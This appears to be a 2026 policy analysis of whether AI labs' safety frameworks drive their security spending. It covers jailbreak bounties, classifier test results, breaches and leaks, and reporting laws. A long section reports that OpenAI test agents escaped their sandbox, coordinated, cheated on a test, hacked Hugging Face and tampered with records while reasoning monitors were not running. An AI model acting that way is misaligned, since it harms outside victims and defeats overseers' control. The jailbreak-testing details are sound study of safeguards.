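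Her complaint applies especially to the claim about safety policies, which nobody has yet put into a form that a reviewer could check. Anthropic could do so without much difficulty by listing the protections it thinks the policy produced and giving reviewers the planning documents, staff assignments and budgets for each from before and after the commitment. Reviewers could then report whether managers had cited the policy when they moved people onto the work, without publishing anything that would help a thief or a competitor. METR has so far reviewed how large the risks are, not why the company paid for its protections. But reviewers with near-employee access may be able to see planning memos that would settle the question, and Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026 to propose how governments could support such access more widely.

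## Bug bounties and tests of safeguards

Bug bounties that pay outsiders to find jailbreaks are useful evidence because developers publish the terms and sometimes report how long people spent attacking a safeguard and whether they got through. These reports come closer to measuring protection than a certificate does, though the developer usually designs the test.

### How a bounty works

In July 2026, OpenAI turned its bounty for biological jailbreaks into a standing private programme (OpenAI 2026). It covers only universal jailbreaks that get named models, starting with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, to answer a fixed set of biosafety questions. Researchers have to apply and give their affiliation and experience. The top reward is $50,000, double the previous amount, and OpenAI may pay less for partial success. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement, so the public may never learn what they found.

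Most bounties in the software industry test security by rewarding reports of ordinary flaws, such as a bug that lets a stranger read a customer's files. A bounty for universal jailbreaks tests safeguards, which is closer to what frameworks require. A programme's name doesn't always show which it tests. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers, for example, third-party text that hijacks a customer's AI agent. But it excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI sends reports of unauthorised access to a separate Security Bug Bounty.

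Counting all bounties together would therefore be misleading. SecurityWeek reported that Google had temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its reward programme for open-source software, but this has no bearing on whether Google's models resist jailbreaks. For Google, Meta and xAI, the first thing to check is whether a programme's exclusions mention jailbreaks.

### Jailbreak bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI

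| Programme | Opened | Top reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, unreleased safeguards | Summer 2024 | $15,000 | A universal jailbreak in a high-risk field, such as biological weapons |
| Anthropic, updated classifiers | May 2025 | $25,000 | A universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | $25,000 | One prompt that gets answers to ten questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $25,000, later $50,000 | One prompt that gets answers to five questions |
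| OpenAI, standing programme | July 2026 | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | July 2026 | None announced | A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 for hacking tasks |

The launch dates don't follow the frameworks closely. Anthropic started its 2024 programme almost a year after it adopted its policy, and by then it already had an invitation-only bounty for its released models. OpenAI's first biological bounty, for ChatGPT agent, came in mid-2025, about a year and a half after its framework. The European Code, which calls for bug bounties where appropriate, appeared in July 2025, so it could explain OpenAI's timing about as well as the framework could. It explains the timing of Anthropic's programme less well, because that began a year earlier.

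Anthropic's May 2025 bounty has the clearest link to a framework. Anthropic wrote in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* that it had developed the classifiers under test to help it meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. It then listed a jailbreak bounty among the protections in its ASL-3 report. The published job advertisements lacked such explicit references, but even these aren't conclusive evidence that the framework drove the spending.

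Anthropic ran that bounty before it released the classifiers, whereas OpenAI invited people to attack ChatGPT agent after deploying it. Testing before release can change the decision to release, rather than only prompt repairs afterward.

### How Anthropic's classifiers have performed

For its first large test of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions. It counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None found a universal jailbreak, according to VentureBeat.

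A public test followed in February 2025. It drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, which helped to run the test. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a near-universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The two tests used different questions and different versions of the system, so the second result does not show that the defences had become weaker.

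The result of such a test also depends on what counts as a harmful answer. The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, set a minimum number of topics that an answer had to cover to count as harmful. A higher minimum would have made the same classifiers look stronger.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

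Its successor, described in full in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), checks conversations in two stages. First, a probe that uses very little computing power reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it writes, and flags suspicious exchanges. A stronger classifier then reads the question and answer together in each flagged exchange. An earlier design that applied this kind of classifier to every exchange more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in human testing, but needed 50% more computing power. The final system uses the stronger classifier only on flagged exchanges, so it adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. In a month on real traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

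Testers spent 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break the new approach. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Outside testers included the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The paper lists Karnofsky among the people who gave feedback, which is a small sign that the people responsible for the policy followed the research.

A successful jailbreak doesn't always give an attacker the model's full abilities. When Anthropic tried some jailbreaks on a test of PhD-level science, the model's score fell from 74% to as low as 32%. Other jailbreaks harmed its answers less, so attackers could probably find ones that preserve more of its abilities.

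Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has much broader classifiers, which also cover hacking. When they detect a restricted request, a weaker model answers it instead. Participants in the model's bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked only for a specific task. In an automated test by Anthropic, 5.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56.6% on Claude Opus 4.8, though most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that breaking its cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

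### The UK institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has its experts attack safeguards and records how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. This is better evidence than a developer's bounty because the developer doesn't choose the testers or grade the results. The institute broke every system it tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the effort some models required for certain kinds of harmful request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, reports that the time required rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released about six months apart.

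These headline figures compare models without naming their developers, so we can't tell from them whether Anthropic's safeguards improved faster than OpenAI's. But two of Davies' other findings are relevant to the claim about safety policies.

First, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). If safeguards got stronger automatically as models improved, the correlation should be much stronger. Davies attributes the gains to engineering investment, which supports the first part of Anthropic's claim, that investment rose.

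Second, getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers had evidently put much more protection against a danger that their frameworks single out. This supports the second part of the claim, that the money went to things the policy requires. It doesn't settle the third part, because a company worried about bioweapons, or about the publicity if someone used its model to make one, would choose the same priority without a framework.

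Seven hours is close to the ten that a sceptical commenter on Karnofsky's post guessed would be enough to jailbreak almost any model. It is far less than the thousands of hours spent in Anthropic's bounties, but those totals combine the time of many people with different skills. The 183 participants in the first bounty averaged about 16 hours each. Anthropic acknowledged that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first session, though the bounty's 1,000 hours had produced none.

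The hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak may not remain a good measure of safeguards for long. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If the search is automated, the cost of the attack matters more than the expert time it would have taken.

### What payouts do and don't show

Few payouts can mean that the safeguards were strong, the scope was narrow or the reward was too low. If one person had won the $15,000 prize in Anthropic's first test, participants would have averaged at most $5 an hour, which may have deterred skilled people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) initially covered the model in only one product, so a jailbreak that worked elsewhere would have earned nothing. When OpenAI doubled the reward that July, it didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier one. It may have wanted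 to attract better testers after a few months with little activity, or it may have had more money to spend.

A high number of payouts is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the safeguards are weak, or that a generous programme has attracted good researchers and pays them promptly. Payouts for partial success also complicate the count, because they are at the company's discretion.

Counts of jailbreaks also depend on how long people had to look. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, reported that 130 of its catalogued jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Some of that drop probably reflects progress, but 0DIN had to stop testing Fable 5 early, when Anthropic suspended access days after the launch, and it expected the Fable 5 count to rise.

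People can also disagree about whether something is a jailbreak worth counting. SecurityWeek reported that soon after Fable 5 came out, someone claimed to have broken its safeguards and Anthropic disputed the claim. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it.

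A shared scale would make counts easier to compare, but a jailbreak's score can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The number of severe jailbreaks could therefore fall because public hacking tools improved, even if safeguards didn't.

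### Why an expensive safeguard is better evidence

A bounty costs a large developer almost nothing. Anthropic paid $55,000 in the public test and got publicity and free labour in return. Software companies with no safety framework run bounties too. A bounty is therefore weak evidence that a safety framework drove the spending (a likelihood ratio not much above 1), unless it explicitly tests something the framework requires, as Anthropic's did in May 2025.

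The classifiers themselves were a much bigger sacrifice. If a developer spent $1 billion a year on running its models, a 23.7% increase would cost another $237 million. Customers would also complain about refused requests, and sales staff would have reason to want the filters loosened. A company is unlikely to accept all this for appearances when a cheaper filter would look much the same from outside. Something inside the company must have countered these pressures, and Karnofsky says it was the policy. The updated version Anthropic activated in May 2025 may have cost less, so the 23.7% figure is not a reliable measure of what ASL-3 cost.

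Since then the classifiers' overhead has fallen to about 1% of computation, so their continued use is weaker evidence that the safety policy drives spending. A company might keep a safeguard with so little overhead for its reputation alone. The research that reduced the overhead was also an investment, but any business has reasons to cut its computing bill.

The main burden of Fable 5's safeguards falls on users. The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to block, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to harmless users. It isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05%, which is a share of requests. If each session had 20 harmless requests, and each had a 0.05% chance of refusal, about 1% of sessions would be affected. The disruption also varies widely between users. Independent testers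 could not fully evaluate the model because it diverted or refused some of their prompts, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI.

The safeguards affected biologists most. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it knowingly launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it retrained the classifier, which reduced these blocks by about 85%. The alternative to a broad block, it says, was to delay the launch by weeks or months. The block therefore also had a commercial benefit, since it let Anthropic start selling the model sooner. It had this benefit only because the company thought it couldn't release the model without protection. A safety framework is supposed to create that constraint, but law or government pressure could have the same effect.

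Whether an expensive classifier is evidence that safety policies drive spending also depends on what it blocks. One of Fable 5's classifiers is meant to stop distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic presents this as a safety measure, but it also protects the business. Another covers help with building frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the outcry over Anthropic's original plan to make those answers subtly worse. Within days, Anthropic switched to using a weaker model instead. The fact that a classifier angers customers therefore doesn't prove that it exists because of a safety policy.

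The cyber classifiers raise a harder problem for Anthropic's claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the classifiers. Job postings miss this kind of internal transfer, and it came just before a dangerous model's release, as the framework explanation predicts. But the model's system card discusses cyber risk separately from the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic was apparently willing to make a large, urgent and unpopular effort against a danger outside those evaluations.

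Some of that effort had a documented outside cause. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, the US government restricted access to the model, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Spending on safeguards can be a response to a government order, but no such order explains the biological classifiers of May 2025.

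Those earlier classifiers may still have helped. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its previous work, and Karnofsky thinks building the first ones gave the company skills it could use against other kinds of misuse. If the policy led Anthropic to build the first classifiers, it also made the cyber classifiers quicker to build, even though cyber misuse was not part of the original goal.

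## Disclosed breaches and leaks

Intruders aren't limited to the targets and rules a developer sets for a bug bounty, so a breach can expose a weakness the developer never thought to test. The notice a company publishes afterwards is often more useful evidence than the breach itself, because it may describe which protections were in place, which were missing and what the company was doing about the gap. Companies seldom publish such details at other times.

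### How to read an incident

Six questions bring out most of what an incident can show:

1. What did the intruder reach? Losing model weights is different from losing source code or customer data, or from letting a stranger use a model. Frameworks deal mostly with weights.
2. What kind of attacker was it? A control meant to stop criminal gangs hasn't failed if a state agency gets past it.
3. Did the framework cover that asset and that attacker? If not, the incident can't show that the company broke its framework, though it may show what the framework neglected.
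4. How did the company find out? An alert from its own monitoring is a better sign than a call from a victim or a journalist.
5. Who made the incident public, and how long after it happened?
6. What does the company say about its controls? The most valuable details are when it began installing them and what prompted it to.

The last question matters most for the claim that safety policies drive spending, because companies sometimes give a cause when they answer it. Their answers also need the most caution, since a company that has had a breach or leak has an incentive to appear to have been fixing the problem already.

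### Why a count of breaches is poor evidence

A long list of disclosed breaches can result from good monitoring as well as from neglect. Suppose intruders get into a developer's systems 20 times in each of two years. In the first year, the developer notices five of the intrusions and announces two. It then buys better monitoring, and in the second year it notices 15 and announces six. The public count has tripled, although the number of intrusions is the same.

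Companies also choose what to announce. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees and the board that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from The New York Times. The executives had reportedly seen no need for an announcement because the hacker took nothing about customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Anyone who counted OpenAI's breaches at the end of 2023 would have missed this one. (It can't count against OpenAI's safety framework, which the company adopted only that December.)

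The executives' reasoning reflects a gap in the law. American states require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, but have no similar general rule for the theft of a company's own secrets. This is one reason companies say early in their incident notices that customer data is safe.

Attackers also prefer valuable targets. The developer with the best model will probably attract more capable thieves than one whose model is two years out of date, and it may suffer more breaches despite better defences. Comparing breach counts could therefore rank developers' security in the wrong order.

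### OpenAI's unfinished rollout

The most informative incident of 2026 about what drives spending was fairly small. In May, attackers planted malicious code in TanStack, a widely used collection of open-source software, as part of a broader campaign. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the code reached two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from the internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

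The repositories also held the certificates used to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. The company replaced them as a precaution, so everyone using its Mac apps had to update by June 12. It could hardly have required the update without explaining why. If the same attackers had stolen something customers didn't need to replace, the incident might never have become public.

OpenAI said the attack succeeded because the two devices didn't yet have new settings that would have blocked the download. After an earlier attack through Axios, a code library, the company had sped up its rollout of several controls against this kind of threat, including a setting that makes a computer wait before installing newly published software. In May, it was still introducing these controls in phases.

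In the notice, OpenAI names an incident as the cause of a security investment, which is nearly conclusive evidence for the incident explanation of these particular controls. However, "accelerated" suggests that OpenAI had planned at least some of them before the Axios attack, and OpenAI does not say why. The framework could have prompted the original plan, but any software company has reason to install such controls, and the stolen material was on the corporate network, whereas frameworks emphasise model weights.

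OpenAI had a motive to mention the unfinished rollout, because it sounds better than no rollout. But OpenAI also admitted that it knew about the danger and had left two devices exposed, which makes its statement more believable than one that only flatters the company. It didn't disclose how many devices already had the settings, so the breach could reflect bad luck or a slow rollout. Either way, an outsider who saw only the breach would have concluded that OpenAI was neglecting this part of its security when it was increasing its efforts there.

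### Anthropic's leaks

Anthropic had two leaks in March 2026, neither of which involved a break-in. First, Fortune found that the company had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its next model, Mythos. Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the second leak contained around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. The second leak exposed no model weights, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

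Anthropic called the second leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", so a strict count of breaches would leave it out. A researcher at the security firm LayerX thought someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, its normal safeguards failed to stop the release of half a million lines of code.

In April, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic had intended to give only about 40 companies access. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up, helped the group guess where to find the model. Bloomberg reported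 that the group had been using it ever since, though not for cyberattacks.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". That wording doesn't show whether its own monitoring had detected the access before journalists learned of it. The intruders could use the model, but as far as anyone has reported, they did not have a copy of it. Egress limits would not have stopped people who only logged in and asked questions.

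These incidents are relevant to Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic's attention to weights and egress limits drew effort away from ordinary security. All of them came from ordinary weaknesses: files with the wrong settings, a badly packaged release and a contractor's access. The Claude Code leak was also a repeat. An early version had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, when the company was concentrating on the weights. With more attention to spare, Anthropic might have added a check that prevented the second leak.

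But young companies that release software very quickly make such mistakes even without a safety framework to distract them. OpenAI, which had a different framework, also had an ordinary security gap on two employees' devices that spring. The leaks are therefore only weak evidence that Karnofsky's worry is justified. Stronger evidence would show a specific choice, such as a plan that postponed release checks so that engineers could work on the egress limits.

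The leaks may also have influenced Anthropic's May 5 decision to delay the secure-environment study in favour of general security improvements, which came five weeks after the Claude Code leak and 12 days after Quiroz-Gutierrez's article. Anthropic gave other reasons, but a run of embarrassing incidents could plausibly have prompted the decision too, so outsiders can't assume that the new roadmap led to all the work that followed.

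### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with many of its usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. AI agents (copies of the models working with software tools) got out and attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that some 700 of them joined the attack.

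*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. The test's isolation failed because the agents were allowed to fetch software from an internal service that could reach the internet, and they found previously unknown flaws in that service.

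OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates on which somebody at the company could have realised what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What came to OpenAI's attention | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Continued testing; the leaders of incident response did not grasp the significance even in July |
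| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | A second alert led staff to find that agents had taken over the internal software service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a worried customer |
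| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Investigated, found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 and announced it on July 21 |

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew, but it took about a week to find out, and the victim had already gone public. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it had invested heavily in software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and was running it on much of its training and most internal use of coding agents. This monitoring should have helped, but OpenAI wasn't running it on these tests. Headcount or budget figures would have shown the investment but not this gap in coverage.

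OpenAI adds that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved that monitoring after July, with hindsight, so the result doesn't show what its July software would have caught.

Developers' safety frameworks mostly address theft and misuse by people, but here the attacker was the developer's own model and the victim was another company. OpenAI rated both models involved as "High" in capability under its framework, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The April 2025 version of that framework calls for safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, but it calls for safeguards during development only at the next level, "Critical". The framework therefore put little pressure on OpenAI to monitor an internal test of these two models closely.

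Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training, put its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It describes the cost and the delay to its research as significant. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

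These measures fit the incident explanation very well, since they followed within weeks and address the weaknesses the agents had exploited. But OpenAI also cites the capabilities of its next model, Astra. Using the language of its framework, it says models of that class "may have cyber-critical capabilities", and it extends the monitoring to all their tool use. The incident probably prompted the rule for existing models, while the framework may have contributed to the stricter rule for Astra. A rise in OpenAI's security hiring after July 2026 would be very weak evidence that its framework drives security spending, unless the job advertisements mention framework levels.

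For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text notes. However, OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Forlini. The missed warnings of May and June fall outside that week, so the public still depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of them.

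Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions, across all the major companies. Some of these incidents came to light because one company's embarrassing incident led others to search their own records. This is another reason the number of known incidents can jump in a month without any new ones.

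Outside testers complicate the count further. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI classed incidents involving UK AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, as separate from the Hugging Face attack. When developers share a tester, one badly isolated test environment could produce an incident at each of them, and a count would record the vendor's mistake as several developers' failures. Knowing who ran the environment therefore helps in judging whether a developer's framework or budget was to blame.

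Even the Hugging Face case could count as one incident or several, because the agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, used someone's account on another service, and gained control of part of OpenAI's own network.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its claims "on information and belief", which means the state believes them but doesn't know them first-hand. The state still has to prove the claims, and no court has ruled on any of them.

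OpenAI has already admitted that the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, that staff saw warning signs beforehand, and that it did not extend its usual safeguards to these tests. California goes much further in its lawsuit, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI has a culture of putting growth before safety, and that its public assurances about careful testing were misleading. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI told the Associated Press the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

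California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, about a third. The two figures may not use the same definition, and OpenAI may have found many of the 80 only when it searched old records after July. But if the comparison is even roughly right, an outsider who collected every publicly disclosed incident would have missed most of them, even though OpenAI had just published an unusually detailed report.

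The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. This could be the suit's most important allegation for judging what safety policies achieve. If the state proves that OpenAI failed to follow its safety framework, that would be direct evidence that a published framework did not control what staff did, but a failure to follow routine network access rules would show much less.

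The state may have trouble proving such things without OpenAI's records. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has been transparent with the attorney general's office, according to YAC News. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. Some of that evidence may become public, perhaps including planning memos that show why OpenAI did or didn't pay for monitoring.

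The fines are unlikely to change OpenAI's budget. The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, though a different way of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models. Such an order would be another possible explanation, besides OpenAI's safety policy, for its later spending.

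### What companies have to report

Three sets of rules could require a developer to report an incident. They differ in what triggers a report and who can read it.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
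| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident, which includes a serious cybersecurity breach or the theft of weights | Two to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm; five for a serious breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that would matter to a reasonable investor | Four business days after the company decides that it would | The public |

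SB 53 does not require a developer to report the kind of theft that safety frameworks treat as most serious, a spy copying a frontier model's weights, unless it leads to an injury or a catastrophe. The TanStack attack and Anthropic's leaks fall well outside the law's reporting requirement. The Hugging Face attack also injured nobody, but it might qualify under the trigger for deceptive models because some agents tampered with records of what they had done. The deception must also materially increase the risk of a catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it, so lawyers could dispute whether this case qualifies. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53, though an unfair competition claim can rest on violations of other laws.

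Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked for a stricter law in August, having opposed SB 53 before it passed. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company asking that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI may have changed its mind after the attack, or it may have expected stricter rules anyway and wanted a say in them.

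The European rules come closer to covering stolen weights, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that they may not cover the July attack. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. Companies also report to regulators in confidence, so even perfect compliance would add little to the public evidence.

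Only the securities rules require a company to tell the public, and they apply only to companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic was still private during its leaks in March and April. Now that it has listed its shares, it would have to announce a theft of weights that could hurt its business. The deadline runs from when the company decides that an incident is important to investors, not from the incident itself. The company must not delay that decision unreasonably, and the US attorney general can postpone the announcement for national security reasons. At Google or Meta, a breach that was serious for an AI team might still be too small to matter to the company's investors.

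None of these rules requires a developer to publish a full list of incidents with the date of each control and the reason for it, which would be the most useful evidence here. The Decoder reports that METR has called for something similar, with developers logging every case of agents misbehaving and investigating the worst ones in depth. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to publish annual summaries of the incidents it hears about, starting in 2027. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which developer had them or what it spent in response.

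## Release dates, delays and restricted launches

Release dates are easy to collect because developers have to announce launches, whereas they can keep quiet about incidents. A delay can also be stronger evidence than a company's statements about itself, because it costs revenue. Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026. If a six-week delay cost it even 5% of revenue in that period, it would lose nearly $400 million. The prizes in the public test of its classifiers came to $55,000, so a company that only wanted to look careful could do so for far less than it would lose by holding back a finished model.

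A delayed release is evidence of caution only if the model was already finished. AI models often run late for ordinary reasons, and a company whose model is late anyway loses nothing more by attributing the delay to caution.

### How to check a delay

Judging whether a safety policy delayed a release requires evidence of the planned date from before the delay, such as an executive's forecast, a notice to customers or a leaked draft. If the date first appears in the announcement of the delay, outsiders have only the company's word that it was ever the plan. The company's stated reason, quoted directly, and the protections it finished between the planned and actual dates are also relevant. If it finished none, the model was probably just late. Other events in the same weeks could also explain the delay, especially a competitor's launch, a shortage of computing power or a government order.

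In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's first open-weight model since 2019 would arrive later that summer. On July 11 he wrote on X that OpenAI had planned to launch it the following week but needed time for more safety tests, since nobody can take weights back once they are public. OpenAI released the model on August 5, along with a study in which its researchers had trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework.

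This delay does fairly well on the check because OpenAI gave a specific reason, and the work that appeared afterwards matched both that reason and the framework. But the exact July date comes only from Altman's announcement, and some of the testing may have predated the delay. OpenAI was also giving the model away, so waiting cost it little direct revenue. The Chinese developer Moonshot released a strong open-weight model the same week, which would have given OpenAI a good reason to keep improving its own.

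### The launch of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, the day it launched Claude Opus 4. It launched a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same day under ASL-2. Customer demand and company growth don't explain why two models launched together got different protections, whereas a framework with capability thresholds does. The difference is therefore good evidence that Anthropic used the framework to decide where the protections applied.

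The release of Opus 4 gives little evidence about whether Anthropic built the model's protections sooner because of its framework. No earlier planned release date is public, so Anthropic may have delayed the model until the protections were ready, rushed the protections to meet the launch date, or had both ready anyway. Karnofsky's account fits rushed protections better than a delayed launch.

The activation date also depended on how much doubt Anthropic would tolerate, since it activated the protections without having determined that Opus 4 needed them. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. A company with a different tolerance for doubt could have activated the same protections for the same model months earlier or later.

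### Restricting Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it to only about 40 companies. It feared that attackers would misuse the model's unprecedented ability to find software vulnerabilities, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release*, a machine-written summary of news coverage. (A few outsiders got in on the first day anyway.)

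A developer gives up less by restricting a launch than by delaying it, because it still gets publicity, some income and feedback from users. A short customer list also helps to ration scarce computing power, so a restriction may not be motivated by fear of misuse. By the time Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale that June, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its classifiers and extended the classifiers to cover hacking. One would expect these changes if fear of misuse was the real reason for the restriction, whereas a shortage of chips would not have required them.

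But the restriction, like the hacking classifiers, addressed a danger that the evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not cover, so it is poor evidence of the policy's influence.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in the same month. This took them away from building the products the company sells. The cause of the move is hard to determine because it came about two months after the new roadmap, a few weeks after the leaks of internal files and source code, and just as a model arrived that foreign spies would want to steal.

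### When the government orders it

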